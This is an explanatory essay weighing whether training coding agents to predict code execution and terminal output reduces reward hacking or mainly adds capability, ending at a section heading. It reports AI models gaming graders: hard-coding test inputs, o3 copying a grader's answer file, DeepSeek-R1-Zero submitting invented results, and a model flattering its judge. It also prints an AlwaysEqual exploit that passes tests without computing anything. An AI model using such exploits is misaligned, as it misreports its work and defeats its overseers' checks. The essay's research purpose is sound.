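# World-model training as a fix for reward hacking, and its cost in added capability

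## What are world-model objectives, reward hacking and capability externalities?

World-model training teaches a language model to predict the consequences of actions, such as the value a program will return or the text a terminal will print after a command. Developers use it mainly to build better agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and read the results on their own. It also interests AI safety researchers because coding agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means they get the reward for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. An agent that better understands what its code does might reward hack less often.

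A safety researcher who finds that plausible must decide whether to recommend world-model training to AI laboratories, fund work on it, or publish methods for it. The training may make agents exploit their tests less, but it may also make them better programmers in general, and perhaps better at breaking into computers. Judging whether the trade is worthwhile requires measurements, which are easy to misread, partly because papers use the phrase "reward hacking" for at least three different things.

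### How a language model learns to act

Most of a language model's training consists of next-token prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process treats source code as ordinary text, so the model learns what programs do only as far as this helps it predict the next token of their code.

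Reinforcement learning usually comes later and trains the model on its own attempts. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on agents that work in a terminal, gives the agent a task and up to 16 turns to issue commands. The attempt then earns a reward of 1 if it passes unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the update makes the commands from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

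The grader is whatever decides the reward. In that set-up, it is a set of tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two other common kinds: a reward model trained on preference data and a language model that acts as a judge.

Mid-training comes after general next-token training and before tuning on instructions and rewards. Developers use it to train the model on large amounts of specialised data, and some do world-model training at this stage. *CWM* (2025) describes how Meta did this with its Code World Model.

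### Predicting what code does

A world-model objective trains a model to predict the result of an action. The term covers execution prediction, where the model predicts what a program does when it runs, and state prediction, where it predicts what an agent will observe next after acting in an environment.

Take this function:

```python
def double_until(n, cap):
    while n < cap:
        n = n * 2
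    return n
```

Suppose someone calls `double_until(3, 10)`. An execution trace of the call records each line that runs, with the values of the variables before and after it:

| Variables before | Line that runs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| n = 3, cap = 10 | `while n < cap:` | true, enter the loop |
| n = 3, cap = 10 | `n = n * 2` | n = 6 |
| n = 6, cap = 10 | `while n < cap:` | true, enter the loop |
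| n = 6, cap = 10 | `n = n * 2` | n = 12 |
| n = 12, cap = 10 | `while n < cap:` | false, leave the loop |
| n = 12, cap = 10 | `return n` | the call returns 12 |

In execution prediction, the model sees the function and the call and has to produce the rest. A model that relied on how the code looks might well answer 10, because the variable name `cap` suggests an upper limit. To answer 12 reliably, it has to track `n` through two passes of the loop.

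For state prediction, imagine that an agent is working in a directory that contains only this function, in a file named `double.py`. It issues the command

```
mkdir out && cp double.py out && ls out
```

which makes a new directory, copies the file there and lists the contents. The reply to predict is `double.py`. If the agent issues exactly the same command again, the right prediction is an error message to the effect that the directory `out` already exists, and the copying and listing never happen. The action is the same both times. What changed is the history, and a model that ignores the history will get one of the two replies wrong.

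The two kinds of prediction overlap in practice. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, an agent runs a Python script from the command line, and the model has to predict that the script will run out of memory. To do this, it has to work out how large the script's arrays will grow.

"State" is also a loose term for the target, because the model predicts only the next observation. A terminal's reply shows a few lines about a machine with a whole file system and many running processes, and Shrivastava and colleagues describe it as a lossy projection of the machine's state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who train language models to simulate text-based environments, give the example of a closed drawer in a simulated house. Its contents affect what happens next, but the text the agent reads may never mention them. The model has to infer this hidden state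 as far as that helps it predict the next observation.

### The loss, and the difference from a policy

Write $o$ for an observation, $a$ for an action, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. At step $t$ the agent has seen everything up to $o_t$ and has just taken action $a_t$. The world-model loss is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the observation that actually followed:

$$L_{\text{world}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

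The loss is zero if the model gave the true reply a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave it one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A reply usually has many tokens, so the training code sums or averages the loss over them. Mechanically, this is ordinary next-token training on a particular kind of text.

A policy is the part that chooses. It gives a probability to each possible action in the light of the history so far:

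$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning changes the policy according to reward, but the world-model loss contains no reward and doesn't measure whether an action is good. A model gets as much credit for predicting what happens after an agent deletes a test file as after it repairs the bug. There are partial exceptions. For example, Li and colleagues also train their world model to predict the grader's verdict, a 1 or a 0 for whether the task has succeeded.

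The policy and the world model can be separate networks or the same one, a distinction that Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, an explanatory essay on these methods, sets out. A separate world model serves as a simulator in which some other agent can practise. For the question of whether predicting consequences changes an agent's conduct, the more direct case is the unified one, where the agent itself learns to predict. Shrivastava and colleagues do this by adding the two losses together:

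$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{world}}(\theta)$$

The first term applies to the tokens of the agent's commands and the second to the tokens of the terminal's replies. Those replies are already in the record of every attempt, but standard reinforcement learning computes no loss on them and only lets the agent read them. The second term therefore adds very little computation, and it provides a training signal even when all the attempts fail. The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully. The paper uses 0.05, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into strings of commands whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

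### Variants

Papers differ in what they ask the model to predict and in how they score the answer.

- Output prediction gives the model a program and an input and asks for the result. For `double_until(3, 10)` the answer is 12.
- Input prediction runs the other way: which input makes the function return 12? Here (3, 10) does, and so do (6, 10) and (12, 5).
- Full-trace prediction asks for intermediate values as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, replace the single loss on the final answer with a sum of losses, one for each checkpoint in the program and one for the answer. Their checkpoints are print statements, which another language model inserts. To keep traces short they allow none inside loops, so the six rows above would shrink to roughly one value, that of `n` after the loop ends.
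- Next-observation prediction is the terminal example. The *Qwen-AgentWorld* team applies it to seven kinds of environment, among them terminals, web search and Android phones, with more than ten million recorded interactions.
- Reinforcement learning can also reward correct predictions. The model reasons in writing, commits itself to a prediction, and earns a reward if the prediction matches what happened.

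Correct predictions are simple to reward when the target is a number. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each correct value and 0 otherwise. Free text is harder because two replies can differ in wording but agree on everything that matters. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) handles this with an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The reward is 1 if the vector of the predicted reply is within a set distance of the vector of the real one, and 0 otherwise. This is a mid-training stage, after which the same model goes through reinforcement learning on task success.

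Rewarding a model for its predictions again requires a grader, which the model may learn to exploit. The other objectives in the list don't need a grader when they use the plain log-probability loss, because that loss compares the model's probabilities directly with a recorded fact.

### Three things that papers call reward hacking

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses the term for an agent that gets a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. A small coding case shows how it works. Suppose the task is to write `double_until`, and the agent can see the two tests that will decide its reward: the inputs (3, 10) should give 12, and (5, 40) should give 40. The agent submits this:

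```python
def double_until(n, cap):
    if (n, cap) == (3, 10):
        return 12
    return 40
```

Both tests pass and the reward is 1. On a hidden test with the inputs (1, 100), the code would return 40 instead of 128. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. It is one of six categories in Thaman's benchmark, and some of the others involve no bad code. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log file. It listed the task directory, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never opened the required trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

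The o3 run counted as correct, because the identifiers were right, and also as an exploit. The hack rate, the share of attempts in which an agent exploits the grader, therefore differs from the failure rate, and it depends on which behavior counts as an exploit. Thaman counts any run that matches at least one of the six categories. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three doubtful, because the agent had listed a directory but not used what it saw.

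Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" in a different sense, to mean reaching a right answer by wrong reasoning. Asked for `double_until(3, 10)`, a model might wrongly write that the loop runs three times but still give the correct answer, 12. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full reward. This is a defect in the training signal, but the answer is true, and the model has not tampered with anything or written software that will fail later. Their remedy is to check intermediate values, which they claim effectively eliminates correct answers from flawed reasoning. That claim seems too strong, because the reward is computed by comparing the predicted values with the real ones, without checking the reasoning written between them.

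Reward hacking also includes cases where a model fools another model that judges its predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes an example in which a language model scored simulated replies for realism and accuracy. The model being trained began to praise its own work in the replies, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. In response, the team tied part of the reward to exact automatic checks and had the judge require an exact match wherever the true reply was fully determined. They also showed the judge only the predicted reply, without the reasoning before it.

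*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gives a blunter example from a simulated household. The agent was about to walk to a countertop, and the model predicted that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop or mention anything special about it. The real observation listed an apple, bread, several knives and other items. The judge gave the empty prediction full marks. Agents trained with a judge that awarded partial credit completed 3.6% of the household tasks, against 13.0% with no training and 32.6% with the embedding-based reward. The judge was also unreliable in general, so fooling it may not explain all of that drop, but the prediction objective was clearly exploitable.

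The safety argument for world-model training is about agents that exploit a task's grader, and results about the other two behaviours don't settle it. The same paper reports that its embedding-based reward is less susceptible to reward hacking than a judge model, but that finding is about how to score predictions during training. It remains an open question whether the finished agent would special-case a test suite, as it does for a model that Wang and colleagues have taught to get its intermediate values right.

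### Capability externalities

A capability externality is a gain in general or dangerous ability that is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Shrivastava and colleagues added their prediction loss to make terminal agents more capable, and it did. If a safety researcher promoted the same loss to reduce exploitation, that gain would be a capability externality.

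## Why might predicting consequences reduce exploitation, and why might it not?

The added capability is worth accepting only if better prediction makes agents exploit their graders less. Better prediction might do this in several ways, some of which could work even if others don't.

### Fewer tasks out of reach

An agent that can solve a task honestly has little need to cheat on it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that coding agents typically try to solve the task honestly first and look for a leaked answer once they stall. Thaman cites an earlier argument that whether an agent uses an exploit depends on how complex the exploit is compared with the honest solution, and on how well the agent can search.

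If that is right, world-model training could reduce exploitation by teaching the model to track what code does as it runs. The model would then find more bugs by reading the code and write more fixes that work. Fewer of its attempts would stall, so it would less often reach the point where it looks for a shortcut.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen the effect. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses a common method called GRPO, which scores each attempt in a group of attempts at the same task. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The higher the score, the more the update reinforces the attempt. In an invented example, an agent attempts one task 16 times. If one attempt exploits the grader and the other 15 fail, the exploit scores about 3.9 and is the only behaviour that the update reinforces.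 If 12 of the other attempts solve the task honestly, the exploit and each honest solution score about 0.5, so the update reinforces the exploit much less and also reinforces the 12 honest solutions.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an agent that can trace code better will also solve the tasks on which agents stall. One of Gui's tasks is to fix a memory leak in a Linux graphics driver that occurs when set-up fails midway, which takes much more than following a loop. World-model training might mostly improve the agent on tasks it could already do, where it had the least reason to cheat.

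Developers also replace easy tasks with harder ones as agents improve, and users probably do the same. Gui explains that a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, so people who build training environments look for tasks it solves some of the time. A drop in exploitation on a fixed set of tasks could therefore disappear when harder tasks replace them.

Even if every step holds, the argument isn't specific to predicting consequences. Any training that made the agent a better programmer would have the same effect, because the safety benefit comes entirely from the capability gain.

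### Targets that are hard to game

A test suite covers only some of the cases that matter, so a model can pass the tests without doing the task. Execution prediction avoids this problem because the Python interpreter supplies the correct answer. A model predicting the result of `double_until(3, 10)` gets credit only for 12. This part of the training therefore can't reinforce an exploit of a test suite, and it builds real skill at predicting what code does.

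Training on prediction might also reduce exploitation indirectly. If a developer can reach a given level of ability with more prediction and less reinforcement learning against flawed tests, the model has fewer opportunities to learn exploits. This would matter if reinforcement learning is a main source of exploitation, as Thaman's comparison of two sibling DeepSeek models suggests.

How easily an agent can game the target depends on how training compares its predictions with the truth. The household agents show the risk of having a language model judge the predictions. Even when the judge could give only all-or-nothing verdicts, they completed just 14.5% of their tasks, barely more than without any training. An agent that chooses its own commands can also make prediction easier by choosing commands with predictable results. Something like this happened when Shrivastava and colleagues gave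 the prediction loss too much weight.

The bigger problem is that a sound prediction target doesn't fix the task's reward. In joint training, the model learns from the interpreter what its code does, but it still learns from the tests which code to submit. The version of `double_until` that special-cases two inputs earns the full reward if it passes the tests, even if the model could have accurately predicted its failure on a third input. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that prediction training won't itself teach exploitation, but little reason to expect that it will undo exploitation learned elsewhere.

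### Fewer accidents

Some violations are unintended. Suppose an agent deletes temporary files using a pattern that also matches the test files. If the grader counts failing tests, it now finds none and gives full reward. An agent that had predicted it would delete the test files might have chosen a narrower pattern.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument, saying that training on reward alone leaves agents brittle when they face invalid operations, irreversible changes and failures that show up late. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) gives payments as an example. An agent can't make several payments and then keep the one that turns out to be right, so it has to judge before it acts.

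Guo and colleagues train a model to do this with software tools. The model proposes several calls, forecasts the result of each, and makes the one it predicts is most likely to succeed. It can also refuse when none looks good. After fine-tuning on recorded calls and their results, it predicted success or failure correctly 93.6% of the time, although only 72.8% of its own calls succeeded. Checking before acting is useful because the model was better at recognising bad calls than at avoiding them.

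There is some evidence that prediction training reduces mistakes. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, it cut the share of invalid tool calls on a customer-service benchmark from 24.9% to 8.8%, although it never explicitly penalised them. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of the available tools fits the request. Adding prediction data to the fine-tuning raised the model's score from 58.1% to 76.3%. However, ordinary reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap. After it, a model with no prediction training scored 89.8%, compared with 90.3% for a model that had prediction training during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

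These blunders, such as invented tool names and wrong arguments, usually reduce the agent's reward. An agent trained on reward therefore already has an incentive to avoid them and lacks only the foresight. Reward hacking, however, increases reward, so the agent has an incentive to do it. Better foresight should reduce the cases where an agent disables its tests by mistake, but such cases may be uncommon.

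### Foresight serves any goal

Predicting consequences might not reduce exploitation, because a prediction loss changes what the model knows but not what it is rewarded for. An agent that deletes its tests on purpose has already foreseen the result and prefers it. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) states that in reinforcement learning, the reward function is the only mechanism that shapes behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise attributes reward hacking to a model that optimises exactly what its developers asked for when they asked for the wrong thing.

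Lu and colleagues' method adds the two losses together, as Shrivastava and colleagues do. The trained agent reads the history and chooses an action, as an ordinary agent does, without first simulating outcomes or comparing plans. If an exploit and an honest solution both earn a reward of 1, nothing in the combined loss favors the honest one.

The principle is slightly too strong for language models, which start reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. Some have learned to avoid cheating, and such a model might special-case a test because it didn't predict that its code would fail on other inputs. Better prediction would help here, but only because the model already aims to avoid cheating. It would help a model pursue a different goal equally well.

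*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it comes within a set margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse range of simple goals. The goals can be of many kinds, so competent agents have accurate world models whether or not their goals are good. The theorem also suggests that capable agents learn much of this without being trained specifically to predict, so world-model training may mainly help them learn it sooner or more precisely.

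**The grader is also part of the world that the agent learns to predict.** When a coding agent runs a test suite, the terminal returns the test report, so training the agent to predict terminal output also trains it to predict whether its code passes. Guo and colleagues' system is an extreme case, because the "state" that the model predicts is the benchmark checker's message. Each message is either a pass or an error, which correspond exactly to scores of 1 and 0, so the model learns to predict its reward.

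How an agent uses its knowledge of consequences depends on its incentives. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process, meaning that tampering helps it achieve what it is trained to pursue. They describe design principles that remove this goal even for very capable agents. On their analysis, the remedy is to change how the reward depends on the agent's actions, and improving the agent's predictions is no substitute.

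*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) is a theoretical proposal to make an agent safer by making its world model less complete. The agent works in a room with a human operator. If its world model represents reward as depending on events outside the room, the agent may have a reason to interfere with those events. The proposal therefore penalises world models for the memory they use. Modelling the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so a large enough penalty should make the agent reject the models that would give it a reason to interfere. The result applies to an idealised agent, and nobody could easily confine a coding agent's knowledge in this way, but it does show that a more complete world model isn't necessarily safer.

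**Foresight also helps an agent find exploits.** Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, train models on programming tasks with a grader that has known holes. One hole involves the way Python compares two objects. Applied to `double_until`, the exploit would look like this:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

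def double_until(n, cap):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The function `double_until` returns an object whose `__eq__` method always returns `True`. Python calls that method to evaluate `double_until(3, 10) == 12`, so the function passes every test of this form without computing anything. To predict that the trick will work, a model has to know which code runs during the comparison and what it returns. Execution prediction teaches this kind of knowledge. Beigi and colleagues found that the ability to predict what the grader accepts appeared before sustained hacking began. They call the wider capability dual-use because a model can also use it to satisfy both the grader and the task.

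An agent could still find the exploit by trial and error without this understanding, but the understanding lets it work the exploit out and adapt it when the tests change.

### Planning inside an imperfect model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) presents a formal theory of model exploitation, in which an agent with an imperfect world model finds behaviour that does well according to the model but badly in reality. In reward hacking, the agent exploits the grader instead.

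Suppose an agent has to update a company's database and can either rehearse the update on a copy or run it directly. In this invented example, its world model never predicts that an update will fail, so it estimates the value of rehearsing at 0.8 and of running the update directly at 0.9. The actual values are 0.8 and 0.3, so an agent that plans with this model picks the worse option.

The paper's definition generalises this reversal. Let $T$ be the true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and let $T'$ be the learned one. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under $T$, with later rewards counting for less. The two models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

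$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Under this definition, a world model can misjudge the value of every policy and still be safe, as long as it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

According to the main theorem, exploitability is almost impossible to avoid when the agent has a large set of policies to choose from, meaning a set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

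For any policy, the proof compares the small adjustment that would raise its estimated value fastest under each model. If these directions of steepest improvement differ somewhere, some adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after that adjustment form an exploitable pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the models must rank all policies alike.

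The result still holds if the agent is restricted to the policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to nearly deterministic policies. Restricting it to a finite list of policies doesn't generally solve the problem either. Under mild conditions, there is always some imperfect reward function that never reverses the true ranking of the policies on such a list, but the paper shows that those conditions don't guarantee an equally safe imperfect world model.

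A reversal can be too small to matter, however, so the paper also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if each prefers its favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the model's error, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states after the same action. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the models can't be $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the agent plans no further ahead than a "safe horizon" $H$. This is the larger of the two solutions of

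$$(H-1)(H-\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The horizon here is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only about ninefold, to 101 steps. An agent that plans over 100 steps with an error of 0.01 gets very little protection, because the theory excludes only reversals larger than about 50, and the most reward that any policy could collect is 100. This bound is tight, since the paper constructs a case that reaches it.

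The theorem applies most directly when an agent chooses or learns its behaviour inside the learned model. Using a world model as a simulator for training is one example. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which a language model's predictions of experimental results serve as the reward. The method rescales the predictions against real runs at every training step, which should correct general over-optimism. But the rescaling preserves the predictions' order, so it can't fix errors where the model ranks a bad experiment above a good one.

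Guo and colleagues' tool-using model is a milder case, because it predicts only one step ahead. The more candidates it considers, the more chances it has to pick one that its own predictor overrates. This did no visible harm to its overall success rate, which rose from 85.8% with one candidate to 90.7% with 64, although gains on the largest category of tasks stopped at around 16 candidates.

When prediction is an auxiliary objective, as in the work of Shrivastava and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, the agent acts in the real environment and receives its reward there. A wrong prediction increases the prediction loss, but the agent never earns reward in an imagined terminal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that auxiliary prediction will cause exploitation. It also assumes finite sets of states and actions and an agent that can see the full state, which a terminal agent can't.

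The paper adapts its definition of model exploitation from Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank policies differently in a fixed environment. It proves that every case of model exploitation can be converted into a case of reward hacking, but not the reverse. Suppose the intended reward favors one action and the flawed reward favors another, regardless of the state. Errors about the environment can't affect how either reward ranks policies that always take the same action, so even a perfect world model would leave the conflict between the two rewards in place.

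### A toy model with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the arguments oppose each other. Let $p$ be an agent's chance of solving a task honestly, spread evenly over the range shown. Let $e$ be the net payoff of exploiting, which is the chance that an exploit works minus deterrents such as the expected penalty for being caught. The agent exploits when $e$ is greater than $p$.

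| Case | Range of $p$ | $e$ | Share of tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before world-model training | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Training helps only honest work | 0.2 to 1 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Training helps exploits as well | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 | 50% |

If $a$ is the lowest value of $p$, and $e$ is at least $a$, the share is

$$\frac{e-a}{1-a}.$$

This is 0.2 divided by 0.8 in the second row and 0.4 divided by 0.8 in the third. After training, the agent in the third row is better at honest work but also cheats more. The break-even payoff is 0.52, so exploitation falls if training raises the payoff by less than 0.12 and grows if training raises it by more.

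Better foresight could also lower the payoff, because the agent might realise that a reviewer will catch a crude exploit. If $e$ fell to 0.3, the share would drop to 12.5%. The drop requires a real chance of being caught and a penalty the agent has learned to avoid, so it depends on oversight as well as prediction.

The effect depends on which tasks improve. Before training, the agent exploits the tasks where $p$ is below 0.4. If training raises $p$ only on the easier tasks, the agent becomes more capable but still exploits 40% of all tasks. If training does lower this share, but developers add harder tasks until $p$ again runs evenly from 0 to 1, the share returns to 40% when $e$ is 0.4 and rises to 60% when $e$ is 0.6.

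Reinforcement learning keeps changing how real agents behave, so they don't follow a fixed rule. *SimHack* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can discover initially rare hacks and rapidly amplify them, and that the same starting model can develop very differently under different training recipes. A small increase or decrease in how often an agent first finds an exploit could therefore have a large effect on how much it exploits later.

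World-model training could plausibly raise both $p$ and $e$, and it is unclear in theory which change would matter more, so training could either reduce or increase exploitation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) observes that research on reward hacking lacks a theory of when and why it happens, so there is no accepted way to derive the answer from first principles.

The most useful experiment would be a matched comparison, in which two models have the same data, compute and later training and differ only in whether they received the world-model objective. Researchers would train both with the same exploitable grader and record their hack rates throughout, since a comparison made only at the start would miss any later amplification. They would also need to estimate the two quantities in the toy model separately:

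- Honest ability is the success rate on the same tasks after the researchers have closed the known loopholes, reported separately for the tasks on which agents tend to cheat.
- Exploit ability is the success rate when the researchers reopen the loopholes and instruct the model to use them. This leaves out deterrence, which they would have to test by varying the chance of detection and the penalty.

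If a model with world-model training hacks less than one without it, the reason could be that it learned to predict consequences or just that it became a better programmer. To separate the two, researchers need a third model that became equally good at solving tasks without exploits through ordinary coding training. If the third model exploits just as rarely, learning to predict consequences made the agent safer only by improving its programming.

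## What has been measured about world-model training and exploitation?

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares hack rates with and without execution or state prediction, either on Thaman's benchmark or on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a study may still exist.

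Two papers each report that a form of world-model training reduces "reward hacking", but they measure how a model learns to predict.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wang and colleagues presented StepCodeReasoner at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to predict what short Python programs do. OpenAI's GPT-4o inserted print statements, called anchors in the paper, after important assignments and before each function returns, and a Python interpreter supplied the true values. The training programs have about four anchors on average and at most ten.

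The model first imitated 17,332 worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning on 18,796 problems, with five responses to each. In a response, it reasons about the next print statement, commits to a value, and repeats this until it gives its answer. If the problem asks for an input, the model must first commit to one, then trace the program from there.

To turn the reward for each correct value into an update, the method scores the value against the other responses' values at the same anchor, using the GRPO formula, and adds a bonus if later values are also correct:

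$$A_i = A_i^{\text{group}} + 0.3\, r_i \left(1 + \bar r_{>i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the value at anchor $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\bar r_{>i}$ is the share of later anchors that the response gets right. Suppose three of the five responses are right at the second of four anchors. The GRPO part gives each of them about 0.82 and each wrong response about −1.22. A response that is also right at the last two anchors gets a bonus of 0.6, for a total of 1.42. One that is wrong at both gets a bonus of 0.3, for a total of 1.12. The final answer has a separate reward, worth as much as all the anchors together.

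Wang and colleagues measured the results on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions, by asking for each function's output:

| Model | Steps correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model with reward for the final answer only | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Imitation, then reward for the final answer only | 66.3% | 84.5% |
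| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The last two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, since the models share the imitation stage and differ in what the reward covers. Rewarding the intermediate steps improved them and also improved the final answers by 7 points. This is good evidence that checking intermediate values teaches a model to trace programs better.

Wang and colleagues take the gap between the two columns as evidence of reward hacking, which they define as reaching a right answer by wrong reasoning. The gap shrinks from 18.2 points to 10.9. It is a rough measure, because one column counts steps and the other counts whole problems, but the figures still show that the problem remains. StepCodeReasoner got 19.3% of steps and 8.4% of final answers wrong. The CRUXEval functions have 3.2 anchors on average and at most 7, so even if every wrong answer came with seven wrong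 steps, those would make up only about 18% of all steps. Since 19.3% of steps were wrong, some right answers must have followed wrong steps.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a program changes the capitalisation of some strings and joins them. The response gets three of the six printed values wrong, including the value that the function is about to return, but then contradicts its own trace by giving the correct final answer. It earns 1.48 out of a possible 2, with full reward for the answer. Rewarding the steps reduces the reward for flawed reasoning but still leaves it high.

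None of these experiments contains an exploitable grader. The interpreter determines every correct value, and the model has no tools to read or change the check. It also can't special-case a test suite, because it isn't writing the program. Both models in the controlled comparison learned to predict execution, so the difference between them shows the effect of changing the reward scheme and can't show whether training on execution prediction has an effect.

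The skill also depends partly on writing out the trace. Without the print statements, StepCodeReasoner's average fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on CRUXEval and from 86.5% to 77.0% on similar problems from LiveCodeBench. Both are slightly below CodeReasoner-7B's averages of 86.0% and 77.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised execution reasoning, which may be true, but a coding agent usually works on programs without these print statements. If tracing did make an agent more honest, some of the benefit might appear only when something prompted it to trace.

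The method made the model slightly better at writing code. Its average score across three sets of programming problems was 64.8, compared with 63.4 for the untuned base model. Scores rose from 88.4 to 90.1 on HumanEval, from 83.5 to 85.0 on MBPP, and from 18.2 to 19.4 on LiveCodeBench. The 3.5% gain that the paper highlights is relative to CodeReasoner-7B, which scored 62.6, below the base model. The paper gives no error margins, so the 1.4-point gain over the base model could be partly noise.

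### A prediction reward that is harder to fool

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (February 2026) addresses reward hacking more directly, claiming that its embedding-based reward is less susceptible to it than a judge model is.

The method splits the model's own attempts at the tasks into training examples, each consisting of a history, an action and the observation that followed. A helper model trained on a tenth of the examples predicts the rest. About 30% are easy to predict, and the method keeps only one in ten of these so that training concentrates on observations the model can't already predict. The method then uses GRPO to train the model to predict observations, with no reward for completing tasks.

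The paper tested this on simulated household tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and on customer-service tasks with Qwen3-8B, averaging over three evaluation runs:

| Training | Household tasks completed | Customer-service tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The models got better at predicting. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had made a prediction, accepted 11% of the household predictions made before training and 67% of those made after. For customer service, the share rose from 13% to 61%.

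The evidence about hacking is weaker. The paper doesn't count how often the judge gave full marks to an empty prediction, as it did in the countertop example, or how often a bad prediction passed the embedding test. Apart from that example, the claim rests on how well agents performed after training with each kind of reward. Agents trained with the judge did much worse on the household tasks. Training with a judge achieved almost nothing on customer service, where agents completed 31.3% of tasks when the judge gave all-or-nothing marks and 33.7% when it gave partial credit.

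Task performance can collapse like this even without a judge to fool, so hacking isn't the only possible explanation. When the researchers kept the embedding reward but left all the easy examples in the data, household success fell to 2.9%, lower than with either judge. The paper attributes this to invalid actions, which made up 43% of the weaker model's attempts.

The human ratings check the embedding reward more directly, although the paper doesn't use them this way. Before training, the reward accepted 16.8% of household predictions, 5.8 points more than the annotators did. After training, it accepted 76.2%, and the gap was 9.2 points. For customer service, the gap grew from 5.9 points to 12.8. If the model had learned to satisfy the embedding test without predicting well, the gap would have grown far more. Some of the growth could still be mild exploitation, or chance, since each human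 figure comes from only 100 predictions. The annotators rated no predictions from models trained with a judge, so the two rewards can't be compared on this measure.

Embeddings have weaknesses too. According to the paper, a threshold that is too loose encourages generic descriptions, the same kind that fooled the judge. Embeddings also change little when a structured reply is missing a field, so for customer-service tools the method scores predictions mainly by how much of their wording overlaps with the true reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, notes that rewards based on matching strings avoid reward hacking by construction but can't distinguish a correct paraphrase from a factual error.

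Code largely avoids this trade-off because an interpreter can supply exact values. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether intermediate values were correct, it was right 72.6% of the time. This supports the view that language models judge predictions poorly and that developers should use automatic checks where they can.

That advice applies to training the predictor. The household and customer-service experiments measured only how many tasks the finished agents completed, so they don't show whether those agents would exploit a flawed test of completion.

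### Whether prediction explains the gains

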